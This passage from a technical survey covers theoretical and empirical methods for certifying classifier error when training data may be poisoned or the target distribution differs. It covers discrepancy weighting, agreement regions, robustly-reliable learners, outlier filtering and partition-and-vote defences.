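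Their measure of difference is the discrepancy, the largest gap between a classifier's error on the source distribution Dᵢ and its error on T:

disc(Dᵢ, T) = max over h in the class of |err_Dᵢ(h) − err_T(h)|.

If a source has discrepancy q, the best classifier for T has an error on the source at most q above its error on T. Apart from sampling error, a classifier trained on the source has a source error no higher than that, and its error on T is at most q above its source error. Its error on T is therefore at most 2q above the best classifier's, apart from sampling error. If the source is T with a share η of its probability replaced, q is at most η, which gives the earlier limit of 2η for a class with an error-free classifier.

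For several sources, let h_w be the classifier with the lowest weighted error on the data, h* the best classifier in the class for T, and nᵢ the number of examples from source i. Konstantinov and Lampert prove that, with probability at least 1−δ,

err_T(h_w) ≤ err_T(h*) + 2·Σ wᵢ·disc(Dᵢ, T) + 4·Σ wᵢ·Rᵢ + 6·√(ln(4/δ)/2)·√(Σ wᵢ²/nᵢ).

Rᵢ measures how well the class can fit random labels on the examples from source i. The last term is smaller when the weight is spread across sources. With ten sources of 1,000 examples each and δ = 0.05, it is 8.9 points if the weights are equal and 28 points if one source has all the weight. The discrepancy term is smaller when the weight is concentrated on sources that resemble T. The algorithm minimises the sum of these two terms, with a constant that sets their relative importance.

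To estimate a discrepancy, the algorithm searches for a classifier that does well on the trusted sample and badly on the source, or the reverse. It flips all the labels in one of the two datasets and trains on both together. The search is approximate, so the estimate may be too low.

Konstantinov and Lampert first tested the method on reviews of 957 Amazon products, where the learner had to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. For each product, it had 100 trusted reviews of that product and 100 reviews of every other product. The average error was 28.9% with weighting, 30.1% with only the trusted reviews and 31.2% with all the reviews merged. The experiment included no attack, so it tests how the method handles less relevant data.

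A second set of experiments used photographs of animals, divided into 59 untrusted sources and one trusted sample, each with 500 images. In each run, Konstantinov and Lampert corrupted some or all of the sources in one of six ways, such as shuffling the labels or blurring the images. They tested each type of corruption on 85 yes-or-no questions about the animals, for 510 combinations in total. With 50 sources corrupted, weighting did significantly better than the trusted sample alone in 442 combinations and about equally well in the other 68. With all 59 corrupted, the two did about equally well in all 510. The corruptions were crude and none was designed to defeat the weighting, so the results do not show how well the method would work against an adversary who knew about it.

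The bound is also weak when D and T differ for reasons other than poisoning. In the cut-off example, a cut-off of 0.50 has an error of 5% under D and 50% under T, so the discrepancy between D and T is 45 points. The bound therefore allows an excess error of 90% for a clean source, even though the learner learns the correct cut-off from it. Because discrepancy does not distinguish poison from a harmless difference in the population, the method may discard a useful source.

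*On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) identifies other limits of this approach. The adversary in the 2019 model can change a source's distribution but not individual examples, and the method needs a trusted sample. In the 2020 model, all honest sources have the same distribution, and the adversary may completely rewrite a fixed share of the sources. If that share is below one half, the learner can approach the lowest error in the class without trusted data. The honest sources are then a majority, and each is a representative sample, so they give similar error estimates for every classifier. A corrupted source can escape detection only if its estimates are close to theirs.

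The learner must keep the sources separate, since Konstantinov and colleagues prove that no robust method applied to the merged data can achieve this. The number of examples per source must also grow, and adding more sources is no substitute. Once half the sources are corrupt, the uncorrupted ones are no longer a majority, and the learner again needs trusted examples to identify them.

### What a good test result leaves open

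The certificate applies to one finished model, so a defender whose data is badly poisoned may learn only that the target error is below 23% and have no way to reduce it.

The certificate also limits only the average error over T. An adversary can make a model misclassify one particular person without noticeably changing that average. Certifying the error on a small group within T requires test examples from that group. If the group makes up 2% of T, a target sample of 1,000 has only about 20 of its members, so the margin for the group is 27 percentage points. The certificate also doesn't cover hidden triggers that do not occur in the target sample.

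An upper limit on a model's error does not show how close the model is to the best one available. PAC verification addresses that question. According to *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024), Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff formalised the problem. A verifier with few examples questions an untrusted learner and should either obtain a classifier close to the best in the class or reject the learner's answers. According to *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026), the aim is for the verifier to need fewer labelled examples than it would to learn the class by itself. Because the verifier must question the learner, such protocols suit a company that buys a trained model from a supplier better than one that has only a poisoned dataset.

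### When the data sample is still worth having

A defender with labelled examples from T could ignore the data sample and train on those. In the realizable setting, m clean examples from T give an error of order d/m, where d is the VC dimension, while a large poisoned sample guarantees an error of at most 2ηC. The poisoned sample therefore gives the better guarantee roughly when

m < d/(2ηC).

With η = 1% and C = 10, as in the cut-off example, the right-hand side is 5d. Since d = 1 there, about five trusted examples are enough to replace the poisoned sample. Training on 500 examples from T gives an error of at most 0.74% with 95% probability, compared with up to about 20% from the poisoned data. For a class with d = 10,000, matching the poisoned sample's guarantee would take about 50,000 trusted examples.

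Fan, Gao and Klusowski (2023), in *Robust Transfer Learning with Unreliable Source Data*, analyse the same choice for noisy labels. In one of their examples, a linear rule with s relevant features out of p determines how likely each label is, and the rule for the source data differs from the target rule by an angle of at most Δ, in radians. With n source examples and m target examples, the lowest achievable excess error is, up to constants and logarithmic factors, the smaller of

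(s·ln p)/n + Δ² and (s·ln p)/m.

With s = 10, p = 1,000, n = 100,000, m = 1,000 and all constants set to 1, the target sample alone gives an excess error of about 7 percentage points. Adding source data whose rule is off by 5 degrees reduces this to less than 1 point, but beyond about 15 degrees the source data no longer help. Fan and colleagues' method does not require the angle as an input. It follows the target data wherever they clearly favour one label and uses the source data elsewhere. However, their model assumes that the source examples are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, so the result does not cover an adversary who inspects the clean sample before altering it.

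A simpler procedure does cover that adversary if the target sample is sealed. The defender trains one model on the data sample and another on half of the target sample, then tests both on the other half and keeps the better one. With 1,000 target examples, the test uses 500, and the margin for two candidates is 6.1 points. The defender benefits from the data sample's size if that sample is good. If it is heavily poisoned, the model trained on trusted examples will usually do better on the test and be kept.

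## Certifying with unlabelled examples from the target distribution

A defender often has inputs from T without their labels, such as scans from a new hospital that no doctor has examined. The defender can use these inputs to estimate how often two labelling rules disagree on T. That rate bounds the extra error from choosing the wrong rule, even though the inputs can't show which rule is correct.

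### Where every surviving classifier agrees

The certificate assumes that the same true rule gives the correct labels under both D and T (the realizable setting) and that the defender has an upper bound on the contamination rate η. The defender can then derive the certificate in four steps.

1. Keep every classifier in the class that makes at most ηn mistakes on the corrupted sample S′. Call these the survivors.
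2. The true rule makes no mistakes on the clean sample, and the adversary altered at most ηn examples, so the true rule is a survivor.
3. If all survivors give an input the same label, the true rule gives it that label too, so the label is correct.
4. A learner that returns any survivor h can therefore be wrong only where the survivors disagree, and

err_T(h) ≤ Pr[the survivors disagree on x], with x drawn from T.

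The defender estimates the right-hand side by counting the target inputs on which the survivors disagree, then adds a Hoeffding margin. The target sample must be sealed because S′ determines where the survivors disagree, so an adversary who has read the target inputs can distort the estimate. Even then, a label on which all survivors agree is correct.

The argument doesn't use the VC dimension or a limit on how much more likely an event can be under T than under D. It also holds for any n, although a small sample leaves more survivors.

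In the cut-off example with n = 1,000 and η = 1%, suppose the training data is uncorrupted. The defender cannot know this, so they must consider every cut-off that makes at most ten mistakes. These cut-offs range from about 0.54 to 0.56 and disagree on 20% of T. With 1,000 target inputs, the certificate is about 24%, while the learner's actual target error is about 0.5%. More target inputs would shrink the margin but not the 20%, which comes from the defender's uncertainty about the training data. A test on 1,000 labelled examples gave 4.4% for the same classifier.

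The next table shows how attacks change the set of survivors.

| What the adversary does | Surviving cut-offs | Share of T without a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.54 to 0.56 | 20% |
| Relabels the ten examples just above 0.55 | About 0.55 to 0.57 | 20% |
| Replaces those ten with correctly labelled examples elsewhere | 0.54 to 0.57 | 30% |
| Relabels the twenty examples just above 0.55, exceeding the budget | 0.56 to 0.58 | 20% |

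Within the budget, the adversary can only make the learner less certain. In the last row, however, the true cut-off no longer survives. All the survivors mislabel the inputs between 0.55 and 0.56, so the learner certifies wrong labels on 10% of T. The defender gets no warning, because some survivors remain.

The certificate also fails if the correct labels in the target population follow a different rule. If the target cut-off is 0.57 and the training data are clean, the learner wrongly certifies the label 1 for inputs between 0.56 and 0.57, and no number of unlabelled inputs can reveal the error.

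If only the average error matters, the defender can return the midpoint of the surviving cut-offs, as the earlier learner that knew η did. With untouched data, the midpoint differs from every other survivor on at most 10% of T, so the certificate falls to about 14%, including a margin that covers the regions on both sides. The 20% figure measures how many individual predictions could be wrong.

### A corruption level for each prediction

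A learner can report how much corruption each prediction withstands, instead of fixing η in advance. In *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*, Balcan, Blum, Hanneke and Sharma define a robustly-reliable learner as one that returns a label and a corruption level for every input. The label must be correct whenever the true rule belongs to the class and the adversary has altered at most that fraction of the data. This must hold even if the adversary chose the corruptions to attack that one input. A learner that always predicts 0 does not meet this definition, even though corruption never changes its predictions.

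Their learner handles a test input x as follows.

1. Among the classifiers that label x as 0, find the lowest share of mistakes on S′.
2. Do the same for the classifiers that label x as 1.
3. If the two shares are equal, abstain. Otherwise, predict the label with the lower share. The level is the higher share minus 1/n.

In the cut-off example with clean data, some cut-off that labels x = 0.57 as 1 makes no mistakes, while any cut-off that labels it as 0 makes at least 20. The label 1 is therefore correct if the adversary altered at most 19 examples. The limit is about 9 examples for x = 0.56 and about 49 for x = 0.6.

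Any program that finds the classifier with the fewest training mistakes can do this calculation. Adding n + 1 copies of x labelled 0 to the training data forces the program to choose a classifier that labels x as 0, because a classifier that got x wrong would make more mistakes than one that got x right and everything else wrong. Each test input requires two such searches, and for many classes even one search is computationally hard when the data contain errors.

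An adversary can still make the learner abstain by lowering a prediction's level. Balcan, Blum and colleagues determine exactly which inputs are safe from this attack. An input keeps a level of at least η under every attack within the budget if all the classifiers that disagree with the true rule on at most 2ηn clean examples give it the same label. In the cut-off example, those classifiers are the cut-offs between 0.53 and 0.57, so 60% of T is safe and 40% is not.

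No other learner that satisfies the definition for every sample can protect more inputs. If some classifier g disagrees with the true rule on x and on at most 2ηn clean examples, the adversary can corrupt the data so that it is the same under both rules, as in the earlier argument. A learner that certified either label for x would then be wrong under one of the two rules.

This result refers to the clean sample, which the defender doesn't have. The defender can use S′ alone to find the inputs on which all classifiers with at most 3ηn mistakes agree, all of which are safe. The extra ηn allows for the corruptions already in S′. In the example, if the data is untouched, these classifiers are the ones with cut-offs from 0.52 to 0.58. The defender would conclude that an adversary could force abstention on at most 60% of T, while the exact figure is 40%.

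The protected region can be small in high dimensions. Take linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin, with inputs spread uniformly over a ball in d dimensions. The share of D on which an adversary could force abstention is at most

π·√d·(2η + ε),

where ε is the sampling error. For η = 1%, ε = 0.1% and d = 9, this is just under 20%. In 100 dimensions it is 66%, and beyond about 230 the bound says nothing. If events are up to C times as likely under T as under D, the bound for T is C times as large.

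For linear classifiers, there is also an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the dimension. It assumes malicious noise, where the examples that the adversary may replace are selected at random. It also requires inputs from an isotropic log-concave distribution, which has mean zero, variance 1 in every direction and a density whose logarithm is concave. The standard Gaussian is an example. The algorithm first uses an existing noise-tolerant method to find a classifier with error of order η under D. The true boundary must then make a small angle with the one found, so the two classifiers can disagree only on inputs that are close to the boundary or very far from the origin. The algorithm certifies all other inputs, which leaves a share of D of order √d·η uncertified, up to logarithmic factors.

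In the agnostic setting, no classifier in the class labels every input correctly, so the guarantee is weaker. The adversary can make the learner certify a wrong prediction only on an input that every low-error classifier in the class also gets wrong.

Training labels may be expensive too. A version of the learner goes through the training inputs in order and requests a label only if the remaining candidates would label that input differently. It protects the same region with far fewer labels when η is small. For the cut-off class with 100,000 examples and η = 0.1%, it needs a few hundred labels, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

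### Clean training data and a different target

The guarantee for a single prediction holds wherever the test input comes from, but the number of certified predictions depends on the test distribution. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) analyses this dependence for clean training data, where the surviving classifiers are those that make no training mistakes.

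For a distance r, take every classifier that disagrees with the true rule on at most r of D, and let u(r) be the share of T on which these classifiers do not all agree. The disagreement coefficient from D to T is

Θ = the largest value of u(r)/r over all r > ε.

With a large enough clean sample, the expected certified share of T is at least 1 − Θε − δ. In the cut-off example, the classifiers within distance r are the cut-offs between 0.55 − r and 0.55 + r. They disagree on a fraction 20r of T for r up to 5%, so Θ = 20. When T = D, Θ = 2.

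The certificate can succeed even when D and T have no inputs in common. Suppose D is uniform between 0 and 0.7 and T between 0.8 and 0.9, with the true cut-off still at 0.55. A cut-off above 0.7 would get about 21% of the training examples wrong, so it does not survive when η = 1%. Every surviving cut-off is therefore at most 0.7 and gives all of T the label 1, so the certificate covers all of T. The bound 2ηC is useless here because no finite C exists.

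If T instead lies in a gap in D that contains the true cut-off, the survivors disagree on all of T, and the learner abstains on every target input. Earlier, one correctly labelled example was enough to raise the target error to 50% in such a case.

Combining the two papers' results gives a bound for a poisoned sample and a different target together. Under any attack within the budget, the survivors all lie within distance 2η + ε of the true rule, so the uncertified share of T is at most

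Θ·(2η + ε).

In the cut-off example, the bound is 40% plus sampling error. It follows in one line from the two analyses, but neither paper states it, since the 2023 theorem assumes clean training data.

### Accepting or rejecting a whole target

Finding where the surviving hypotheses disagree can take exponential time. Older guarantees for a change of distribution rely on measures such as the discrepancy, and computing these also involves searching the whole hypothesis class. In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024) avoid the search by allowing the learner to return no hypothesis.

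In this model, the learner receives labelled examples from D and unlabelled inputs from T. It either rejects, or accepts and returns a classifier. In the realizable setting, it must satisfy two conditions.

- Soundness: with probability at least 1−δ, if the learner accepts, the classifier's target error is at most ε.
- Completeness: if the inputs have the same distribution under T as under D, the learner accepts with probability at least 1−δ.

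Soundness requires no assumption about the target inputs, so acceptance certifies the learner's error on the target. Completeness is a much weaker requirement, since a learner can satisfy it and still reject every target distribution that differs even slightly from D.

If no classifier is perfect, the achievable error depends on

λ = the smallest value of err_D(f) + err_T(f) over all classifiers f in the class.

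The learner must then guarantee a target error of at most Cλ + ε, for some constant C. No learner can avoid the dependence on λ, because it can't tell from unlabelled inputs whether the correct labels have changed.

The main example is a halfspace, a classifier that assigns a different label to each side of a flat boundary. The training inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution in d dimensions, and the setting is realizable. The algorithm first checks the labels of about d^(log(1/ε)) training examples (omitting constants in the exponent). If both labels occur, the boundary is close enough to the origin to locate accurately.

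1. Write the labels as +1 and −1, multiply each training input by its label, and average the results. The average points almost at right angles to the boundary.
2. Among the boundaries with this direction, choose the one that makes the fewest training mistakes.
3. Mark as uncertain every input on which two halfspaces very close to this one would disagree.
4. Count the target inputs in the uncertain region. If their share is small enough, accept and return the halfspace. Otherwise, reject.

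This is the agreement argument again, with a geometric description of the region in place of a search through the class.

If every training example has the same label, the boundary is far from the origin and the examples contain almost no information about its direction. The obvious classifier, which gives every input that label, works under D but would fail if many target inputs lay beyond the boundary.

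Counting disagreements doesn't help here. In 100 dimensions, two halfspaces whose boundaries lie at distance 10 from the origin in opposite directions disagree on fewer than one Gaussian input in 10²¹. Yet about half of Gaussian inputs lie at least that far from the origin, and for each of these inputs, some halfspace at this distance would separate it from the rest. A large share of inputs would therefore remain uncertain unless the training sample were exponentially large.

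The algorithm instead checks the moments of the target inputs, which are the averages of products of their coordinates. If every moment up to a degree of order log(1/ε) is close to its Gaussian value, few target inputs can lie far out in any direction, including the unknown one. For instance, if the second moments match, at most 6.3% of T lies at distance 4 or more from the centre along any given direction. If the moments match up to degree eight, at most 0.16% does. When the moments pass the full check, the algorithm accepts and gives every input the common label.

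The whole procedure takes time of order d^(log(1/ε)), again omitting constants in the exponent. This is far below exponential time but can still be impractical. In 100 dimensions, for example, there are about 350 billion moments of degree eight or less. For halfspaces whose boundary passes through the origin, the running time is polynomial in d and 1/ε, even with imperfect labels.

Moments also give a general method for other classes. After checking the moments, the learner fits a low-degree polynomial to the training labels and predicts according to its sign. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan prove that this works if two low-degree polynomials sandwich the true rule f, so that

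p_down(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ p_up(x) for every input x,

and the average of (p_up − p_down)² under D is small. The squared difference between two polynomials is itself a polynomial. If the moments match, its average is therefore nearly the same under T as under D. An ordinary approximation to f might be accurate on D and very poor on inputs that are common only in T, but a sandwich limits the error at every input.

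Moment tests tend to reject the targets that matter most in poisoning. In the cut-off example, the variance of the inputs under T is a hundredth of their variance under D, so a moment test would reject T. With clean data, counting disagreements would certify at least 92.6% of T in most samples. For a small group or a narrow band, the agreement region may therefore be worth the extra computation.

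### Tolerating small shifts and abstaining on single inputs

Moment tests can also reject a target that is almost identical to D. If one of 1,000 target inputs has a coordinate of 20, that input adds 25.6 million to the average eighth power of the coordinate, which is 105 for a standard Gaussian. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) therefore removes such outliers and tests what remains.

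Their procedure compares the target inputs with a reference sample of inputs from D.

1. Among low-degree polynomials whose average square on the reference inputs is at most 1, find the one with the largest average square on the target inputs.
2. If that average is below a set limit, stop.
3. Otherwise, find a threshold such that the polynomial's square exceeds it much more often on the target inputs than on the reference inputs.
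4. Remove the target inputs above the threshold and return to the first step.

Each removal takes many target inputs for every input expected from D, so the procedure discards few inputs that look like ordinary data. Afterwards, the square of every low-degree polynomial has an average over the remaining target inputs that is at most a constant multiple of its average under D. This weaker condition can replace exact agreement between the moments because the argument only requires the gap between the sandwiching polynomials to stay small on T.

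A learner can use the result to decide more tolerantly whether to accept a target distribution. It accepts any target whose total variation distance from D is at most θ. The error is at most a constant multiple of λ, plus 2θ + ε. The learner also accepts any target under which no event is more than twice as likely as under D. This includes D restricted to a group that makes up half of it, but the theorem does not guarantee acceptance for a group that makes up 10%.

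Alternatively, the learner can abstain on individual inputs and classify the rest of the target. This is PQ learning, which Goel and colleagues credit to Goldwasser, Kalai, Kalai and Montasser (2020). P is the training distribution and Q is the test distribution, written D and T here. The learner returns a classifier and a rule for when to abstain, with two guarantees in the realizable setting.

- The probability that it makes a prediction on an input from T and gets it wrong is at most ε.
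- The probability that it abstains on an input from D is at most ε.

The learner therefore abstains on T with probability at most ε plus the total variation distance between D and T. This bound can be useless when T is a group or a narrow band. In the cut-off example, the distance is 90%, but in most samples a learner with clean data needs to abstain on at most 7.4% of T.

PQ learning is harder than accepting or rejecting the whole target, and a PQ learner can be converted into one that accepts or rejects. For Gaussian halfspaces in the realizable setting, the outlier procedure reduces the running time of PQ learning from exponential in a power of d to d^(log(1/ε)), the same as the test above. With imperfect labels, abstaining less means making more errors. If the learner may abstain on a share q of D, its error on T is of order λ/q, plus ε. Choosing q of order √λ balances abstention against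 error, and no method can improve on the √λ in general. With λ = 1% and all constants set to 1, the learner abstains on 10% of D and is wrong on about 10% of T.

### Filtering poisoned training data

All these methods for a different target use unaltered training inputs from D. Outlier removal also works on poisoned training inputs, since a defender can compare them with a clean reference sample from D. Goel and colleagues use this approach to derive a learner for nasty noise that achieves error ε when the noise rate is a small enough constant fraction of ε, but their result assumes T = D.

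In 2025, Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues improved the filter and lowered the error under bounded contamination to 2η + ε, close to the lowest that a deterministic learner can guarantee. The filter needs clean unlabelled inputs from D but no clean labels.

1. Use the reference inputs to select the low-degree polynomials whose average absolute value under D is tiny.
2. Discard every training input at which one of these polynomials takes an extreme value.
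3. Find the selected polynomial with the largest total over the remaining training inputs. Stop if the total is small.
4. Otherwise, find a threshold that the polynomial's absolute value exceeds at least R times as often on the training inputs as on the reference inputs. Discard the training inputs above it and return to the third step.

At most one in R of the discarded inputs is clean, apart from a small allowance for sampling. The learner then chooses the polynomial with the smallest total absolute error on the remaining labels.

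Without the filter, one poisoned input far from the origin could ruin the fit, because a polynomial can take very large values there. The true rule takes only the values +1 and −1, so if a polynomial p approximates it well, p² − 1 is close to zero on average under D. The filter keeps the total of p² − 1 small on the training data too, so p can be large on only a few of the remaining inputs. Where p is not large, a poisoned example can add only a limited amount to the error of p.

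For bounded contamination, it is therefore enough that some low-degree polynomial approximates the true rule under D. Earlier methods with comparable error guarantees needed a sandwich, which can require a much higher degree. For an intersection of k halfspaces, which labels an input 1 only if it satisfies all k linear conditions, the exponent of d in the running time changes from order k⁶/ε⁴ to order log(k)/ε⁸, up to logarithmic factors. The new exponent grows much more slowly with k, but it can be larger than the old one when ε is small.

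Under heavy additive contamination, where bad examples may outnumber clean ones, an ordinary approximation is no longer enough, because the adversary can add many examples at inputs that are rare under D, where the polynomial may be far from the true rule. Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues show that a sandwich solves this problem too. They raise R in proportion to Q, the limit on the ratio of all examples to clean ones, so that the filter still discards few clean examples. The error is at most Q·opt + ε, where opt is again the lowest error in the class on the whole sample.

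The next table compares running times for a fixed error ε, omitting constants and logarithmic factors in the exponents. A function is monotone if changing a yes-or-no feature from no to yes never changes the label from 1 to 0.

| Class and clean inputs | Bounded contamination, T = D | Heavy contamination, Q = 2 | Accepting or rejecting a different target, clean inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections of k halfspaces, Gaussian | d^(log k) | d^(k⁶) | d^(k⁶) |
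| Monotone functions of d features, uniform | 2^(√d) | At least 2^d | At least 2^d |

The entries of at least 2^d are proven lower bounds, so no algorithm can improve on them. For monotone functions, certifying error on a different target distribution is much harder than learning from poisoned data when the distribution stays the same.

### Poison and a different target together

Few of these theorems allow both a poisoned data sample and a target other than D.

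| Result | Poison in the labelled data | Target other than D |
|---|---|---|
| Robustly-reliable learner, Balcan, Blum and colleagues | Any changes to at most ηn examples | Yes for each certified label, but the published bounds on the certified share concern D |
| Reliable learning under shift, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues | None | Yes |
| Accept-or-reject test, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan | Wrong labels from a fixed distribution, in the agnostic versions | Yes, if the test accepts |
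| Tolerant test and PQ learning, Goel and colleagues | Wrong labels from a fixed distribution, in the agnostic versions | Yes, but the learner may reject or abstain |
| Filtering under bounded contamination, Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues | Any changes to at most ηn examples | No |
| Filtering under heavy contamination, same paper | Any additions within the ratio Q | Only if the clean examples come from T |

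Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues (2026) also give their learner a clean unlabelled reference sample, but it belongs in the bounded contamination setting because they measure its error under D. A guarantee on error under D extends to another target distribution only through the density ratio C, which turns 2η into 2ηC.

The agnostic tests do cover one kind of poisoner, who changes only labels and commits to a strategy before seeing the sample. If a share η of the training labels is wrong on average, the true rule has error η on the training distribution and zero on T. So λ is at most η, and an accepted classifier has target error at most a constant multiple of η, plus ε. This is consistent with the earlier result that η = 0.5% can force an error of 25% on a group of 2%, because the learner may reject. When an attack makes such a high error unavoidable on a small group, a sound test has to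 reject that group as a target.

Heavy contamination covers a different case, in which T is a group within D and the adversary only adds examples. The group's examples are then the clean data, and everything else counts as an addition, including honest examples from outside the group. Suppose there are 100,000 clean examples, of which 10,000 belong to the group, and the adversary adds 500. The true rule makes at most 500 mistakes on the whole sample, so Q·opt is at most 500/10,000, and the target error is at most 5% plus ε. The filter's reference inputs must come from T, and an unlabelled target sample provides them. This application follows from the published theorem by a short derivation. It requires a sandwich of low degree under the group's own distribution, where extreme values must also be rare. The running time grows with Q, so small groups take longer. The bound fails if the adversary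 can also delete members of the group.

The agreement region is the only method here that allows every change within the budget and any target that follows the same rule. For general classes, it requires a search that may be infeasible. For linear classifiers, the polynomial-time algorithm for malicious noise avoids this search if D is isotropic and log-concave. A defender can run the algorithm on the poisoned sample and compute the fraction of target inputs that are too close to the boundary or too far from the origin to certify. That fraction plus the Hoeffding margin bounds the target error without any target labels. However, the theorem does not specify the constants that define "too close", so a defender would have to derive them for the particular distribution before computing the bound.

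## Certifying that predictions would not change under any allowed attack

The agreement method requires searching through every classifier that nearly fits the training data, which is impractical for a neural network. A defender can instead analyse the learner to work out how much its output could change if an adversary altered the data within a stated budget. This analysis covers every attack within that budget in advance and does not require a perfect classifier to exist.

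### Filtering outliers before training

The bound of Steinhardt and colleagues, derived in the first section, is the average clean loss of a reference model θ plus the share of poison times θ's highest loss on any point that passes the filter. If these losses are 0.04 and 2, 3% poison gives a bound of 0.10. Every θ gives a valid bound, so the algorithm searches for the θ that gives the lowest one. It repeatedly finds the point that passes the filter and that the current model fits worst, adds the point to a list, and adjusts the model to lower the bound. The finished list is also an attack. If the loss is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the model's parameters, the gap between the bound and the training loss this attack causes shrinks towards zero as the list grows.

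The experiments used the hinge loss, which is at least 1 on every misclassified point, so a limit on the average loss also limits the error rate. Besides the two approximations already mentioned, the bound depends on convexity, because an adversary could steer a neural network's training into a bad local minimum.

The next table compares the earlier figures for handwritten digits with those for a second image dataset, again with poison equal to 30% of the clean data. A fixed filter uses the true centre of each class, while a fitted filter estimates the centres from the poisoned data.

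| Dataset | Clean examples | Certified limit, fixed filter | Highest error found, fixed filter | Error under attack, fitted filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten ones and sevens | 13,007 | 7% | 4% | 40% |
| Photographs of dogs and fish | 1,800 | 10% | 4% | 22% |

The fitted filter fails because enough poison moves the estimated centres and rotates the region it accepts, so points far on the wrong side pass. With at most 5% poison, Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify a training loss of no more than 0.12 on the digits task using a fitted filter.

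Text was much easier to attack. On IMDB film reviews, 3% poisoned data raised the test error from 12% to 23%, even with a fixed filter. The reviews have 89,527 word features, most of which are irrelevant to the label, so an attacker has many ways to build harmful points that look ordinary. The certified limit was well above the loss the attack caused, so the true worst case is unknown.

These limits apply to the training distribution D. As before, suppose no event is more than C times as likely under T as under D. Since a loss is never negative, the average loss under T is then at most C times the average loss under D. For a group that makes up 10% of D, C is 10, so the 7% limit becomes 70%.

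### Attacks that get past the filter

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) designed three attacks to evade five common filters. The filters discard points that are far from their class centre, far along the line between the centres, far from their nearest neighbours, outside the main directions of variation, or badly fitted by a first model. Adding 3% poison raised the error of a spam classifier trained on the Enron e-mails from 3% to 24%, and the error on IMDB from 12% to 29%.

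The attacks place poisoned points close together, so that each has near neighbours and looks normal. They can also start from a decoy model with low training error but high test error, then search for poison that makes training return that model. The decoy fits the poison well, so discarding badly fitted points does not help. Stronger regularisation, which limits the influence of single points, sometimes made the attacks more damaging because the model could no longer fit the small poisoned part of the data separately.

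None of this refutes the 2017 bound. The 7% and 10% certificates assume fixed filters, whereas Koh and colleagues attacked filters fitted to the poisoned data, and three of the five filters were not part of the earlier analysis. No one had certified a low error on IMDB, either. A defender with a trusted sample from D could fit the filter to that sample, which would at least stop the adversary from shifting the filter.

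Filters for regression, where the model predicts a number, have a similar weakness. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) reports that leading defences fail when the poison resembles clean data. With enough such poison, the clean points can have larger errors than the poisoned ones, as described earlier for TRIM.

### Partition and vote

In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) limit how many models each training example can influence, much like the voting learners described earlier. Their method does not look for the poisoned examples, and it works with any deterministic learner, including a neural network.

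1. A hash function, which turns each labelled example into a number, assigns the example to one of k parts.
2. The defender trains one model on each part.
3. For a new input, the k models vote, and the label with the most votes wins. If there is a tie, the label that comes first in a fixed order wins.

Inserting or deleting one training example changes one part and therefore at most one vote. For this to hold, the part an example is assigned to must depend only on the example itself. If it depended on the example's position in a list, a single insertion could shift every later example into a different part. Training must also be reproducible, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples in each part and fix the random seed.

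Suppose that 50 models vote 35 to 15 for label A over label B. Each changed vote can reduce A's lead by two. After nine insertions or deletions the vote is still at least 26 to 24, but after ten it may be 25 to 25. The prediction therefore withstands nine changes if ties go to B and ten if they go to A. In general, the number is

(winner's votes − runner-up's votes − t) / 2, rounded down,

where t is 1 if the runner-up wins ties and 0 otherwise. With more than two labels, the defender takes the smallest such number over all rivals.

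Replacing an example counts as two changes because it removes an example from one part and may add another to a different part. The 35 to 15 vote therefore withstands only four replacements. With 50,000 training examples, four replacements are a contamination rate of 0.008%.

If the adversary can change only labels, the defender can do better. The inputs are trustworthy, so every model can learn general features from all of them and use labels only from its own part. Levine and Feizi also assign examples to parts by the sorted order of their inputs, so that a changed label affects only one part. The next table gives the number of changes at which half the test images are still both correctly classified and certified. GTSRB contains photographs of 43 kinds of German traffic signs.

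| Dataset | What the adversary can do | Parts | Changes withstood for half the images | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, 60,000 examples | Insert or delete | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% |
| | Change labels | 3,000 | 645 | 93.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 examples | Insert or delete | 50 | 9 | 70.2% |
| | Insert or delete | 250 | 5 | 55.7% |
| | Change labels | 1,000 | 392 | 89.0% |
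| GTSRB, 39,209 examples | Insert or delete | 50 | 20 | 89.2% |
| | Change labels | 400 | 176 | 95.8% |

With k parts, no certificate can exceed k/2, so large certificates require many parts, but more parts leave each model with fewer training examples. On CIFAR-10 with 250 parts, a single model was right only 35% of the time, and the certificates were smaller than with 50 parts. On MNIST, a model trained on 20 images was still right about half the time, and a vote among 3,000 such models was accurate.

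The 50 CIFAR-10 models took about 1.5 minutes each to train, or 75 minutes in total on one graphics processor. The 3,000 MNIST models took about 13.5 hours. Every prediction also requires running all k models, which would take a lot of computation for a large network.

### Making better use of the votes

When there are many labels, a plain vote ignores useful information. Suppose that 20 of 50 models choose A, 15 choose B and the other 15 spread their votes over other labels. A leads by five, so the prediction withstands only two changed votes. If 12 of the last 15 models prefer A to B, a run-off between the two gives A 32 votes to 18, a lead that withstands at least six changed votes. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) uses this kind of two-round vote. Its certificate must also rule out attacks that push A out of the run-off or change its opponent. The method improved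 certified accuracy by up to 3% to 4% when applied to the scheme above and to its extension in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022). With a boosted version of partition-and-vote, the gains over the previous best results were 12% to 27%.

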